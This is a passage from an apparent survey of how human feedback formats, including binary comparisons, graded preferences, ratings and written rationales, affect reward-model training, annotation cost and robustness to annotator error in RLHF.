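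The advantage of collecting reasons shrinks if the model can already predict them. Suppose a language model assigns a 90% chance to accuracy being the deciding feature and splits the rest evenly among the other features. An error-free reason would then provide only 0.75 bits on average, and one well-chosen comparison would provide 0.47.

### When language feedback is provably faster than scores

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) study a learner that tries something, receives a comment but no score, and tries again. The learner starts with many hypotheses about the right answer and discards those that the comments contradict.

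Their measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the greatest number of tries that could each still teach the learner something new. A try counts if two hypotheses fit all the earlier comments but disagree about how well that try will score. Xu and colleagues calculate this for a solution with $L$ steps and $k$ options for each step. The last column, which ignores constant factors, is for five steps with ten options each:

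| Feedback on a wrong solution | Difficulty grows like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only that something is wrong | $k^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first mistake | $kL$ | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | $L$ | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | A constant | 1 |

With only a score, a failed attempt rules out only one of 100,000 solutions. If a critic says that step three is the first mistake, the learner knows that steps one and two are right and has nine options left for step three. Learning from language feedback is exponentially faster because the learner can solve one step at a time. The critique of the rice answer similarly separates the unsafe storage time from the sound advice on containers.

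Xu and colleagues also prove a more general but weaker result. If the comments let the learner distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different scores, learning from comments is no harder than learning from scores, by this measure. Zhang and colleagues use this result to justify the critiques in Critique-GRPO, but such comments speed up learning only if they contain useful information that the score doesn't.

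The learner also has to know what each hypothesis implies about scores and recognise when a comment contradicts the hypothesis. Individual comments can be noisy, but the true hypothesis has to fit them best on average. An annotator who regularly gives the same plausible but wrong reason would violate this condition.

Xu and colleagues tested their algorithm, HELiX, on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, where it did better than a language model that only reasoned about its next move. Both received the same feedback, so the experiments tested the algorithm and don't show whether a model learns more from words than from scores. The theory measures learning by the number of tries, so it doesn't show whether writing a comment is worth the time either.

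### The same pairs in every format

To compare formats fairly, researchers need the same pairs of responses labelled in each one. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia published HelpSteer2-Preference, in which annotators gave ratings, graded preferences and written reasons for the same responses. This allowed the first direct comparison of ratings and preferences on matched data.

Three to five annotators judged each pair. The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The raw preferences scored 0.489. The team then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were more than two points apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping another 22% of pairs, whose average judgement rounded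 to zero, raised it to 0.878.

These increases don't show that the annotators were reliable, because discarding conflicting judgements raises agreement regardless of the judgements' quality. The filtering also increases the annotation needed for each pair. The final 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training, represent more than 20,000 individual judgements.

The team trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these pairs in several ways and tested the results on RewardBench:

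| Training signal | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary labels | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Grades, margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Grades, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Written reasons, then a verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
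| Verdict alone, same set-up | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

Grading preferences by strength helped only with the scaled loss, which gives stronger preferences more weight. Ratings did slightly better than any of the preference labels. Training first on ratings and then on graded pairs with the scaled loss did better still, scoring 93.7. Using binary labels in the second stage gave 92.7, no better than ratings alone.

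The benefit of grades didn't clearly carry over to policies. Policies trained with DPO scored 52.8 on Arena-Hard with binary labels, 52.6 with margins and 52.9 with the scaled loss, each with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points either way.

The last two rows of the table test written reasons. The team fine-tuned the model to read both responses, write the annotator's reason and then give a verdict. This model scored 3.4 points below the ordinary reward model trained on binary labels, but the ordinary model also scores each response separately instead of comparing the two in text. A model with the same set-up that wrote only the verdict scored 90.0, so the written reasons account for 1.9 of the 3.4 points.

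Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses in text is harder than scoring them one at a time. Strong language models that judged this way without training on the dataset also scored fairly low, at 86.7 for GPT-4o and 84.0 for the original Llama model. They suggest the verdict alone did better because the model can work out for itself why a response is better, which works better than relying on people's explanations.

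The results by category suggest a narrower explanation, that annotators' comments on everyday questions may have been poor training for judging maths and code. Adding the reasons lowered the score on maths and code by 6 points but raised it by 2.2 points on hard chat, the category most like the training data. Without maths and code, the two versions differ by only 0.6 points on average.

The training method is another possible cause. Fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing every word of the annotator's reason, so the verdict is a small part of what it learns. Using up to three reasons per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1, which suggests the model had been learning too much from one person's wording. When Li and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to reward matching points instead of words, more human comments did improve EnGRICH's verdicts.

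The comparison may also underestimate what ratings and grades add to binary labels collected on their own, because the annotators had already rated each response in detail before comparing the two. Wang and colleagues also warn that a larger dataset, or one with more structured reasons, could give a different result.

### Adding rationales to DPO

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, report that rationales can reduce the number of pairs by up to two thirds. They add a term to the DPO loss:

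$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s) - \gamma \log \pi(\text{rationale} \mid \text{prompt, both responses, which one is better})$$

Here $s$ is the usual difference in log-probability ratios, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. The policy learns to prefer the chosen response and to explain the choice when asked. It doesn't have to write an explanation when it answers a user.

They support this with an argument from information theory about how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. With $n$ training pairs, their upper limits on this gap are

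$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}\big(I(\theta; Z) + \delta + \eta\big)} \quad \text{with rationales,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{c}{n}\big(I(\theta; Z) + I(\theta; S \mid Z)\big)} \quad \text{without}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\theta$ is the trained model, $Z$ is the label and $S$ is the prompt with its two responses. The term $I(\theta; S \mid Z)$ measures how much the model absorbs about particular responses beyond what the labels require. With rationales, two quantities replace it. One, $\delta$, is what the model still absorbs about the responses once it has the label and the rationale. The other, $\eta$, limits how much rationales vary between pairs with the same label. If the expression in brackets were a third as large, a third as many pairs would give the same limit.

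The argument only works if $\delta$ and $\eta$ are small. In the eight-feature example, someone who knows only which response won still can't tell which of the eight reasons the annotator will give, so $\eta$ is at least 3 bits. Generic rationales therefore meet this condition more easily than those that identify what mattered in a particular pair. The theorem also describes a model that reads the rationale before predicting the label, which a DPO policy doesn't do. And a smaller upper bound on the gap doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

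The claim that training with rationales needs only a third as much data comes from training Mistral-7B-Instruct on the Orca dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. Ordinary DPO levelled off at 9,000 pairs, winning about 60% of comparisons against the same model without preference training. With rationales, the model reached that win rate at 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%.

Much of this gain may come from correcting DPO's known tendency to produce long answers. On Orca, the ordinary DPO policy's answers were 5.6 times as long as those of the policy trained with rationales, even though the chosen responses in the data were shorter than the rejected ones. Just and colleagues note that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. A length penalty might have saved some of the same data, but their main comparison doesn't include one. The policy trained with rationales also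 answered slightly more trivia questions correctly, 35.7% compared with 34.9%.

The content of the rationales mattered. When the researchers shuffled them so that each pair had a rationale from another pair, the resulting policy won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the correct rationales, which won 99%. When they reversed the meaning of each rationale, the resulting policy won 10% and the one trained on correct rationales won 87%. They didn't compare these policies with ordinary DPO, so the test doesn't show how bad rationales have to be before it's better to leave them out.

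The researchers had a language model write all of these rationales, giving it both responses and the label. The rationales therefore contain no information about the annotator's reasons beyond what the label provides. They can only help the policy use what a language model already knows about why people prefer one answer to another. Models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral itself, wrote rationales that worked about equally well.

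The method could still reduce the number of human labels needed, because model-written rationales are cheap. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost 67 cents from a person and 6 cents from a language model at GPT-4's prices. The 6 cents included a short rationale that the model wrote before each judgement, which cost less than 1 cent based on the paper's token counts.

### Strength from signals that cost nothing

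ResponseRank (December 2025) infers the strength of a preference from response times. Kaufmann and colleagues designed it to work with any signal that tends to correlate with that strength, so that developers can use fewer labels without asking annotators for anything more.

The method first groups comparisons within which the signal should mean the same thing, usually those from one annotator, since a fast reader's slow answer may be quicker than a slow reader's fast one. It sorts each group from strongest to weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero at the end. If $s_j$ is the gap that the reward model predicts for the comparison in position $j$, training maximises the probability of the whole order, which is

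$$\prod_j \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i \geq j} e^{s_i}}$$

Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the reward model predicts a gap of 2 for the faster one and 1 for the slower one. The loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss rises to 1.53, although the model still scores the chosen response higher in both comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss would be 0.44 either way. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so developers can mix in labels that have no strength signal.

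The method had saved data when the response times were simulated. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried several real signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses from language models. The table shows how each signal changed accuracy on RewardBench 2, averaged over 30 training runs:

| Signal of strength | Result compared with binary labels |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
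| Annotators' own grade, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Response time | Poor, with no sign of a useful signal |

Response time may have failed as a signal because the recorded times included extra work. The MultiPref annotators also graded their preferences, judged several qualities separately and wrote justifications. Collecting this richer feedback may therefore have obscured a signal that requires no extra annotation.

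With agreement between judgements as the signal, the method matched binary labels using about 30% fewer pairs. This requires no extra annotation if a developer already collects four judgements of each pair. Otherwise it requires much more, since 70 pairs judged four times take 280 judgements, compared with 100 for 100 pairs judged once. The reported test doesn't include a comparison with 280 different pairs judged once, so it shows a reduction in pairs but not in annotation.

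Even random rankings did better than standard binary training on MultiPref's own test set, so part of the benefit did not come from information about preference strength. The ranking loss apparently helped by reducing overfitting. On RewardBench 2, random rankings gave no advantage over binary training. In simulated control tasks, which used the true difference in reward as the signal, policies generally improved, but often by less than the margin of error.

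### What a written reason costs

Reading often takes most of an annotator's time, so asking for slightly more information about each item adds little. Stating a willingness to pay, for example, added at most 10% to annotation times in Whitfill and Slocum's study. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to read and rate a caption. Comparisons were not significantly faster, since they roughly doubled the reading.

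Collecting reasons can also take little effort. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared two long answers about a document, marked passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. They could also add comments.

Spoken explanations took much longer in *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Professional annotators first compared short chatbot responses, then explained their thinking while watching a replay of their own mouse movements and clicks. In an experiment in *ER-Test* (2022), crowd workers were asked to label short film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the words that supported the label.

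| Study | What annotators added | Judgement alone | Judgement with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Marked passages and ticked reasons | 419 s | 455 s |
| *ER-Test* | Highlighted words | 141 s | 263 s |
| He and colleagues | Spoken explanation during a replay | 56–57 s | 333–365 s |

The extra time ranges from 9% to more than 500%. Ticking boxes is faster than explaining, and the annotators who marked passages had already spent about seven minutes reading. Those who explained their decisions aloud had to go back over them.

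Asking for reasons can save a lot of time or none, depending on which of these times apply. In the eight-feature example with a fifth of answers wrong, finding the feature takes about eleven comparison labels or slightly fewer than two reasons. At He and colleagues' speeds, both take about 10 minutes. At CH-Wang and colleagues' speeds, the labels take 75 minutes and the reasons 13. If annotators never made mistakes, three labels or one spoken reason would be enough. At He and colleagues' speeds, asking for the reason would then waste time, because it would take nearly 6 minutes and the labels under 3.

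Cost follows the same pattern if annotators are paid by the hour. A comparison that costs 67 cents would cost 73 cents with ticked reasons and about 4 dollars with a spoken explanation.

The extra 9% in CH-Wang and colleagues' study led to a large improvement. The model rewrote the passages that annotators disliked, one at a time, and was then trained on the results. Human judges gave the policy trained on these rewrites an Elo rating of 1,634, compared with 1,465 for one trained on the comparisons alone, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. However, the experiment was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points.

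Each annotated pair of answers also produced about ten training pairs instead of one, which made the method more than nine times as fast per training pair. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against counting pairs this way. Their results support the warning, since cutting the rewritten pairs from 1,303 to 277 lowered the rating by only 14 points, well within the margin of error.

He and colleagues gave a language model one to eight of an annotator's earlier judgements as examples and had it predict how that person would judge new pairs. Adding the annotator's spoken reasons raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Annotators could have made about five more judgements in the time it took to explain one. But accuracy hardly improved beyond four examples, so reasons may still be worth collecting once more labels stop helping.

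Recordings of mouse movements and clicks take no annotation time, but they lowered accuracy to 45.7% and 49.2%. Even with reasons, the gains were modest. Averaged over all its versions, the method didn't reliably beat a rule that always predicted the person's most common answer.

The *ER-Test* experiment is the most direct comparison of labels and reasons for the same annotation time. The researchers started with 1,000 labelled reviews and calculated that in 48 hours annotators could add either 1,229 new labels or 657 new reviews with both a label and highlights. They then trained a small language model to rely on the highlighted words.

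When annotation time was short, highlighting words in reviews that already had labels helped most. Half an hour of highlighting improved results on reviews from other sources about as much as 24 hours of labeling new reviews. With 48 hours, labeling new reviews did better than highlighting the old ones. On a test where small edits to a review change its correct label, the model got every version right for 77.1% of reviews with new labels, 78.7% with new labels and highlights, and 73.4% with highlights on the old reviews. Adding highlights almost doubled the annotation time per review, so the same time yielded about half as many reviews, but these did roughly as well as labels alone. Highlighting words in a film review is much simpler than explaining a preference between two long answers. Nobody has yet run the same test with human reasons for preferences between language model responses.

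## What annotator errors do to each format

The estimates of how many comparisons a reason can replace assumed that annotators make mistakes at random. But annotators also share habits, disagree with one another and use grading scales differently. Collecting more labels helps with only some of these problems.

In the rice example, an annotator who means to choose A could click B by accident, which is a random slip. Many annotators could choose B because long, well-formatted answers look thorough, which is a shared bias. If both answers were safe, one annotator could prefer the short one and another the detailed one. That is a real disagreement, and neither is mistaken. Two annotators who both prefer A could also use the scale differently, with one calling the difference "slightly better" and the other calling the same difference "much better".

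| Problem | What unlimited labels would show | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The right order, with gaps that are too small | More labels |
| Shared bias | The wrong order wherever the bias outweighs the real difference | Pairs or annotators that the bias doesn't affect |
| Real disagreement | A blend of different people's preferences | Knowing who gave each label |
| Uneven use of a scale | Grades and ratings that mean different things from different people | Comparing each person's grades only with their own |

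### Slips shrink a preference, but a bias can reverse it

Suppose a careful annotator would choose A with probability $p$, and a slip reverses the choice with probability $\varepsilon$. The probability that the recorded label favours A is then

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so slips move the win rate from $p$ to a value $p'$ that is closer to one half but never past it. With a slip rate of 10%, a response that should win 88% of comparisons wins 80%.

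If annotators slip at a rate of $\varepsilon$, finding the better response in a close pair takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. This factor is 1.6 at a slip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

Slips also shrink large gaps more than small ones. At a slip rate of 10%, Bradley–Terry training turns a true gap of 0.5 into 0.4 and a gap of 4 into 2.0, and it can't produce a gap above 2.2, however large the true gap. The ranking stays the same, but the reward model underestimates the biggest improvements, which matters when training involves trade-offs between prompts. A developer who knows the slip rate can correct for this by including it in the loss, as Christiano and colleagues did with a fixed chance of error.

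A shared bias has a different effect. Let $\Delta r$ be how much better A really is, $\Delta \ell$ how much longer it is, and $b$ how much annotators overvalue length. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta r + b\,\Delta \ell)$$

Suppose response A is better than response B by 1, but annotators favor B by 1.5 for its extra length. A then wins only 38% of comparisons. A might still win a majority of ten labels by luck, but with a million labels B is practically certain to win, and the reward model learns to treat length as part of quality. Grades and ratings don't prevent this, because an annotator who overvalues length will also rate B too highly.

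Some biases are easier to remove because they have nothing to do with the content. In the data that Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected, the overall preference was for the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Annotators may have favoured whichever response they read last, although stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order of the responses turns a position bias into ordinary noise. A developer can't do the same with length, because length is part of the response.

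### Disagreement that looks like error

Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous binary labels can't show whether annotators are choosing at random or really disagree. If 30% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour B, treating all of those labels as errors could therefore discard the views of nearly a third of the annotators.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied which explanation is more common in two datasets where several people judged each pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair:

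| Some of the causes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Personal taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| An error in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers pairs where a response contained something false or broken. Some annotators may have missed the problem, and others may have noticed it but considered it minor, so even this row isn't a count of annotator errors. The shares are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, but they suggest that most disagreement comes from the prompts and from people's tastes. It is harder to tell whether the disagreements about length reflect considered preferences or a bias that affects some annotators more than others.

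*Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026), a survey outside AI, found few slips when people judged familiar things. Academics compared pairs of publication venues in their field. Only about 3% of their choices contradicted the ranking inferred from the same person's answers, and 56% of respondents never contradicted theirs. Fields differed in how much their members agreed, which the researchers attribute to real differences in preference. The true slip rate could be higher, because each ranking was fitted to answers that may have included mistakes. Comparing two long chatbot answers is also harder than choosing between journals.

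### Ratings and rankings that contradict each other

Someone's rating of two responses can point to a different winner than a direct comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same responses, from people and from GPT-3.5. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better of two or called them equal. The researchers then converted each pair of ratings into a winner or a tie:

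| Result of comparing the two formats | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, about 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues found that the two formats gave conflicting results about 60% of the time. Most of these conflicts were mild, with a tie in one format and a winner in the other. But when human judgements produced a winner in both formats, the winners were opposite about a third of the time. These contradictions occurred mainly where the two responses were close in quality.

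Switching formats may cause no more contradiction than switching annotators, so the format may not be the main cause. Agreement between one person's choices and the majority choice of three others was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between the human ratings and direct comparisons in the table is about 63%. The Nvidia data support this explanation, because the same people rated and compared each pair and the two results were closely correlated.

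The evaluation format still affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B. When people compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time, Alpaca with the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2%, and Alpaca with the comparison-trained one won 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. The ratings-trained reward model improved on Alpaca alone by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained one by 4.3.

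Uneven use of a scale can explain some contradictions. Suppose annotator $k$ gives a response of quality $u$ the rating $a_k + b_k u$, where $a_k$ is how lenient they are and $b_k$ is how widely they spread their ratings. If one person rates both responses, the difference between the ratings is

$$b_k\,(u_A - u_B)$$

When one annotator rates both responses, their leniency shifts both scores equally and doesn't affect the gap between them. Annotators also differ in how widely they spread their scores, so the order is right but the size of the gap may be wrong. If different annotators rate the two responses, a lenient rating for B and a strict one for A can also put B ahead when A is better. Binary comparisons avoid the problems of both leniency and spread. Graded comparisons avoid the problem of leniency, but one annotator's "much better" can still be another's "better".

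*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu and Singhal, 2025) replaces the grade with a question about which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator who calls every difference "much better" could still answer this, because it requires only an order. The paper's version of DPO uses the answers to set margins, and the resulting policies produced better responses than policies trained with other margins. But the answers came from existing scores or a language model, so the results don't show how reliably people can compare two preferences.

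Developers can also treat ratings and rankings as two imperfect measurements of the same opinion. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) does this for review panels, whose members sometimes rank proposals in a different order from their own ratings. It fits one statistical model to both kinds of data and uses it to look for groups of reviewers with different preferences.

### Whether strong labels are safer

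The main argument for giving strong preferences more weight than slight ones is that annotators should be less likely to rank two responses in the wrong order when they see a large difference between them.

The logistic model of noisy perception supports this. Suppose response A is better than response B by 1, and annotators say "slightly better" when they perceive a difference below 1.5, "better" from 1.5 to 3 and "much better" above 3. About 35% of the "slightly better" labels will be wrong, compared with 18% of the "better" labels and 13% of the "much better" ones. Overall, 27% of the labels are wrong, but they make up 23% of the total weight if the three labels are given weights of 1, 2 and 3. The benefit would probably be larger in real data, because strong labels come mostly from pairs with large differences.

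The Nvidia data fit the same pattern. Annotators preferred the second response more often than the first, by 5.1 percentage points overall, and 3.7 of those points came from pairs labelled "slightly better". If this was a position bias, it mostly affected close choices. Nvidia's annotators also couldn't mark a tie, so some of their slight preferences may have been little more than guesses.

However, the argument covers only errors of perception. An annotator who confuses response 1 with response 2 will reverse a strong preference as easily as a slight one, and someone who mistakes a fluent falsehood for a fact may be very sure of it. In the worst case, the correct labels on a group of similar pairs say "slightly better" and the wrong ones say "much better". With the losses described earlier, this is the share of wrong labels that would reverse the order:

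| Loss | Wrong labels needed to reverse the order |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 50% |
| Margin (1 for slight, 3 for strong) | 43% |
| Soft label (0.75 for slight, 0.95 for strong) | 36% |
| Scaled (1 for slight, 3 for strong) | 25% |

The scaled loss counts a confident label three times as much as a hesitant one, so one confident mistake cancels three hesitant correct answers. It performed best among the graded losses in Nvidia's own tests, but Nvidia had first removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

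Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. For HelpSteer2, they counted a difference of two or more rating points as a strong preference. Weighting by strength reduces the influence of hesitant labels, but it increases the influence of these conflicting ones, whether the annotators made mistakes or wanted different things.

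### Finding the labels that are wrong

Developers can also estimate the strength of a preference without asking annotators to grade it, and use the estimate to look for mistakes. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons, shown in different orders, and averaged the gaps they predicted between the chosen and rejected responses. A refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher than an answer that gave one. Two similar questions in reply to someone who wanted a running routine differed by only 0.003. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models, on average, favoured the response the annotator had rejected.

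The team had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs and compared its labels with the original ones. The labels matched for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the strongest estimated preference, 54.4% of those with estimates near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative estimates. The team also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the weakest tenths made them useful.

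The strongest tenth of the pairs wasn't the best to train on either. The reward model fitted those pairs very quickly and then did worse on new ones, probably because it had learned simple patterns. Soft labels reduced this problem.

For the full dataset, Wang, Zheng and colleagues flipped or softened the suspicious labels and used the estimated strengths as margins. GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting policies clearly better on harmful requests, but the improvement was smaller on ordinary ones.

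This method can flag correct labels as errors. All ten reward models learned from the same annotators, so if those annotators usually favoured long answers, the models would score long answers higher too. A correct choice of a short answer would then look like a mistake, and flipping it would remove some of the evidence against the bias. GPT-4's agreement doesn't rule this out, since it might have the same bias. Anthropic's annotators also judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, so a label that looks wrong by one standard can be right by the other.

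The corrected reward models were worse than the ordinary one at predicting the original human labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the ordinary model had fitted the noise, but it could also mean that the corrections moved the models away from what the annotators wanted.

Later work casts doubt on using small predicted gaps to find pairs that people disagree about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how often a reward model would rank a pair with strongly diverging preferences as more divisive than another pair. Using the size of the gap, ordinary reward models were right 40 to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because they predicted gaps about as large for divisive pairs as for pairs everyone agreed on. A strongly negative gap may still indicate a slip, but a gap near zero doesn't reliably indicate disagreement.

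Richer labels helped reward models identify pairs that divide annotators. One model predicts a mean and a spread for each response, and learns from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences. It identified the more divisive of two response pairs 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, and was as accurate as a Bradley–Terry model at predicting preferences. Another model, trained on all the annotators' 1–5 ratings on HelpSteer2, reached 64.8% but was slightly less accurate at predicting preferences. An earlier method that also predicts a spread but ignores ties and preference strength reached 54.9% and 57.3%, and was much less accurate. The methods differ in other ways too, so the labels may not account for the whole gain. A developer could use such a model to set divisive pairs aside or handle them separately instead of flipping their labels.

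### The same noise in six formats

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared how well different formats tolerate random errors. They used ten simulated tasks, including running, swimming and driving. For each task, a program used the true reward to generate about 10,000 examples of each of six types of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
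- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections of poor behaviour
- descriptions, which assign a reward to a group of similar situations
- comparisons between two such groups

The descriptions contained no words, so the experiment doesn't test written feedback. The researchers added noise by randomly changing the ratings and description rewards, and by recalculating the comparisons from altered rewards. The recalculation mostly flipped comparisons between nearly equal behaviours.

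As noise increased, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved much further from the true reward than those learned from descriptions. Policies trained on descriptions also seemed the most robust, and noise strongly affected them only in the swimming task. Moderate noise sometimes improved a policy, especially one trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that moderate noise works like a soft label because it keeps the reward model from fitting differences between nearly equal behaviours.

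However, descriptions also had the advantage of giving the reward for a single kind of moment, whereas a rating or comparison covered up to 50 steps, and the reward model had to work out which steps mattered. The noise also left out shared biases, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that it may underestimate human misclicks and misunderstandings. The results show that formats can differ in how well they tolerate random errors, but the ranking could change with real annotators.

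If each format produces different errors, combining formats might cancel some of them. Without added noise, averaging the reward models from all six feedback types matched the best single type on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the six types did on average.

### Errors that can be read

A bare label for B doesn't show why the annotator chose it, but a written comment gives other people something to check. If the annotator clicked B by accident, the comment may contradict the label, which a person or a language model can then correct. If the annotator mistakenly believes that rice keeps for ten days, the comment and the label agree, but someone can still look up the claim. If the comment praises B for being thorough, a developer can at least see that length may have influenced the choice.

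*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) argues that when annotators judge whether web pages are relevant to a search, checking a bare label takes as much work as judging the page again. If the first annotator also supplies the passage that the label was based on, a second annotator can read that passage and confirm or change the label.

The same team had trouble with bare labels in an early pilot. Its crowd workers largely agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the official expert labels. The researchers studied the expert labels closely, could not work out the reasons for them, and switched to another dataset.

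A confident but wrong critique can do more damage than a wrong label. A wrong label for B pushes the policy towards everything in B, good and bad, and correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh it. Suppose instead that an annotator writes that A's limit of three to four days is overcautious and should be ten. This critique targets the one figure that matters. In ILF, the model would revise A to give ten days and then learn to write that answer, and choosing the revision that follows the critique most closely would make this more likely. In SDPO, the critique would make the word "ten" more probable and leave the rest of the answer almost unchanged. Automated checks would catch many such mistakes in maths and code, but not in advice about food.

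Li and colleagues' results with a very small critic and Just and colleagues' results with shuffled or reversed rationales suggest that unhelpful text can do real damage. However, most or all of the text in those experiments was unhelpful, whereas a dataset of human critiques would probably contain a few serious mistakes among many good comments.

### Whether asking for a reason improves the label

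Asking for a reason may also prevent mistakes, even if nobody reads it. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Why Is That Relevant?* with more than 10,000 judgements from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers rated how relevant web pages were to a search, on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version they gave only the rating, and in another they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page.

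Workers' labels matched expert judgements more closely when they had to supply a passage. The researchers ignored the passages in this comparison, so the gain came entirely from asking for them. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds on average with the passage and 27 without it, whereas highlighting words in film reviews roughly doubled the annotation time.

McDonnell and colleagues suggest that having to justify a choice makes people think more carefully and discourages cheating, since inventing a believable reason for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the task properly. They didn't test these two explanations separately. Some careless workers may also have avoided the version that required more work, which would improve the labels without changing how anyone judged.

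Using the passages improved the labels further. In one version, a second worker checked the first worker's label and passage and could correct the label. This gave better results than collecting independent judgements with passages from the same number of workers at the same cost. Another method dropped judgements whose passages overlapped little with those other workers had chosen for the same page. This also raised accuracy, because accurate workers tended to choose similar passages.

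That last method would be riskier for preferences between chatbot answers. Someone with an unusual but valid reason would look careless, while annotators who shared a bias towards length would all praise the same detailed passages and pass the check. Researchers can also measure the accuracy of relevance judgements against expert labels, whereas two people can disagree about a poem without either being wrong. And asking for a reason may improve the work of careful professional annotators less than that of anonymous workers paid by the task.

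## Whether stated reasons are the real reasons

Methods that learn from rationales assume that annotators give the real reasons for their choices. Suppose the annotator who chose A in the rice example wrote that A's storage time was safe, but really chose A because it was the shorter answer. A reward model trained on that rationale would learn to score answers on safety, which played no part in the choice. To check, a developer could correct B's storage time and ask the annotator to choose again. An annotator who chose A for safety should now lean towards B, which has the better layout, while one who chose A for brevity would choose it again.

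Without that second question, the developer has to trust that annotators know why they chose and that they had a preference to explain. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) identifies the latter as an unstated assumption of RLHF, which treats each label as a measurement of a preference the annotator already has. Someone who forms a preference only when asked for one may have no earlier reason to report.

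### How well people know their own reasons

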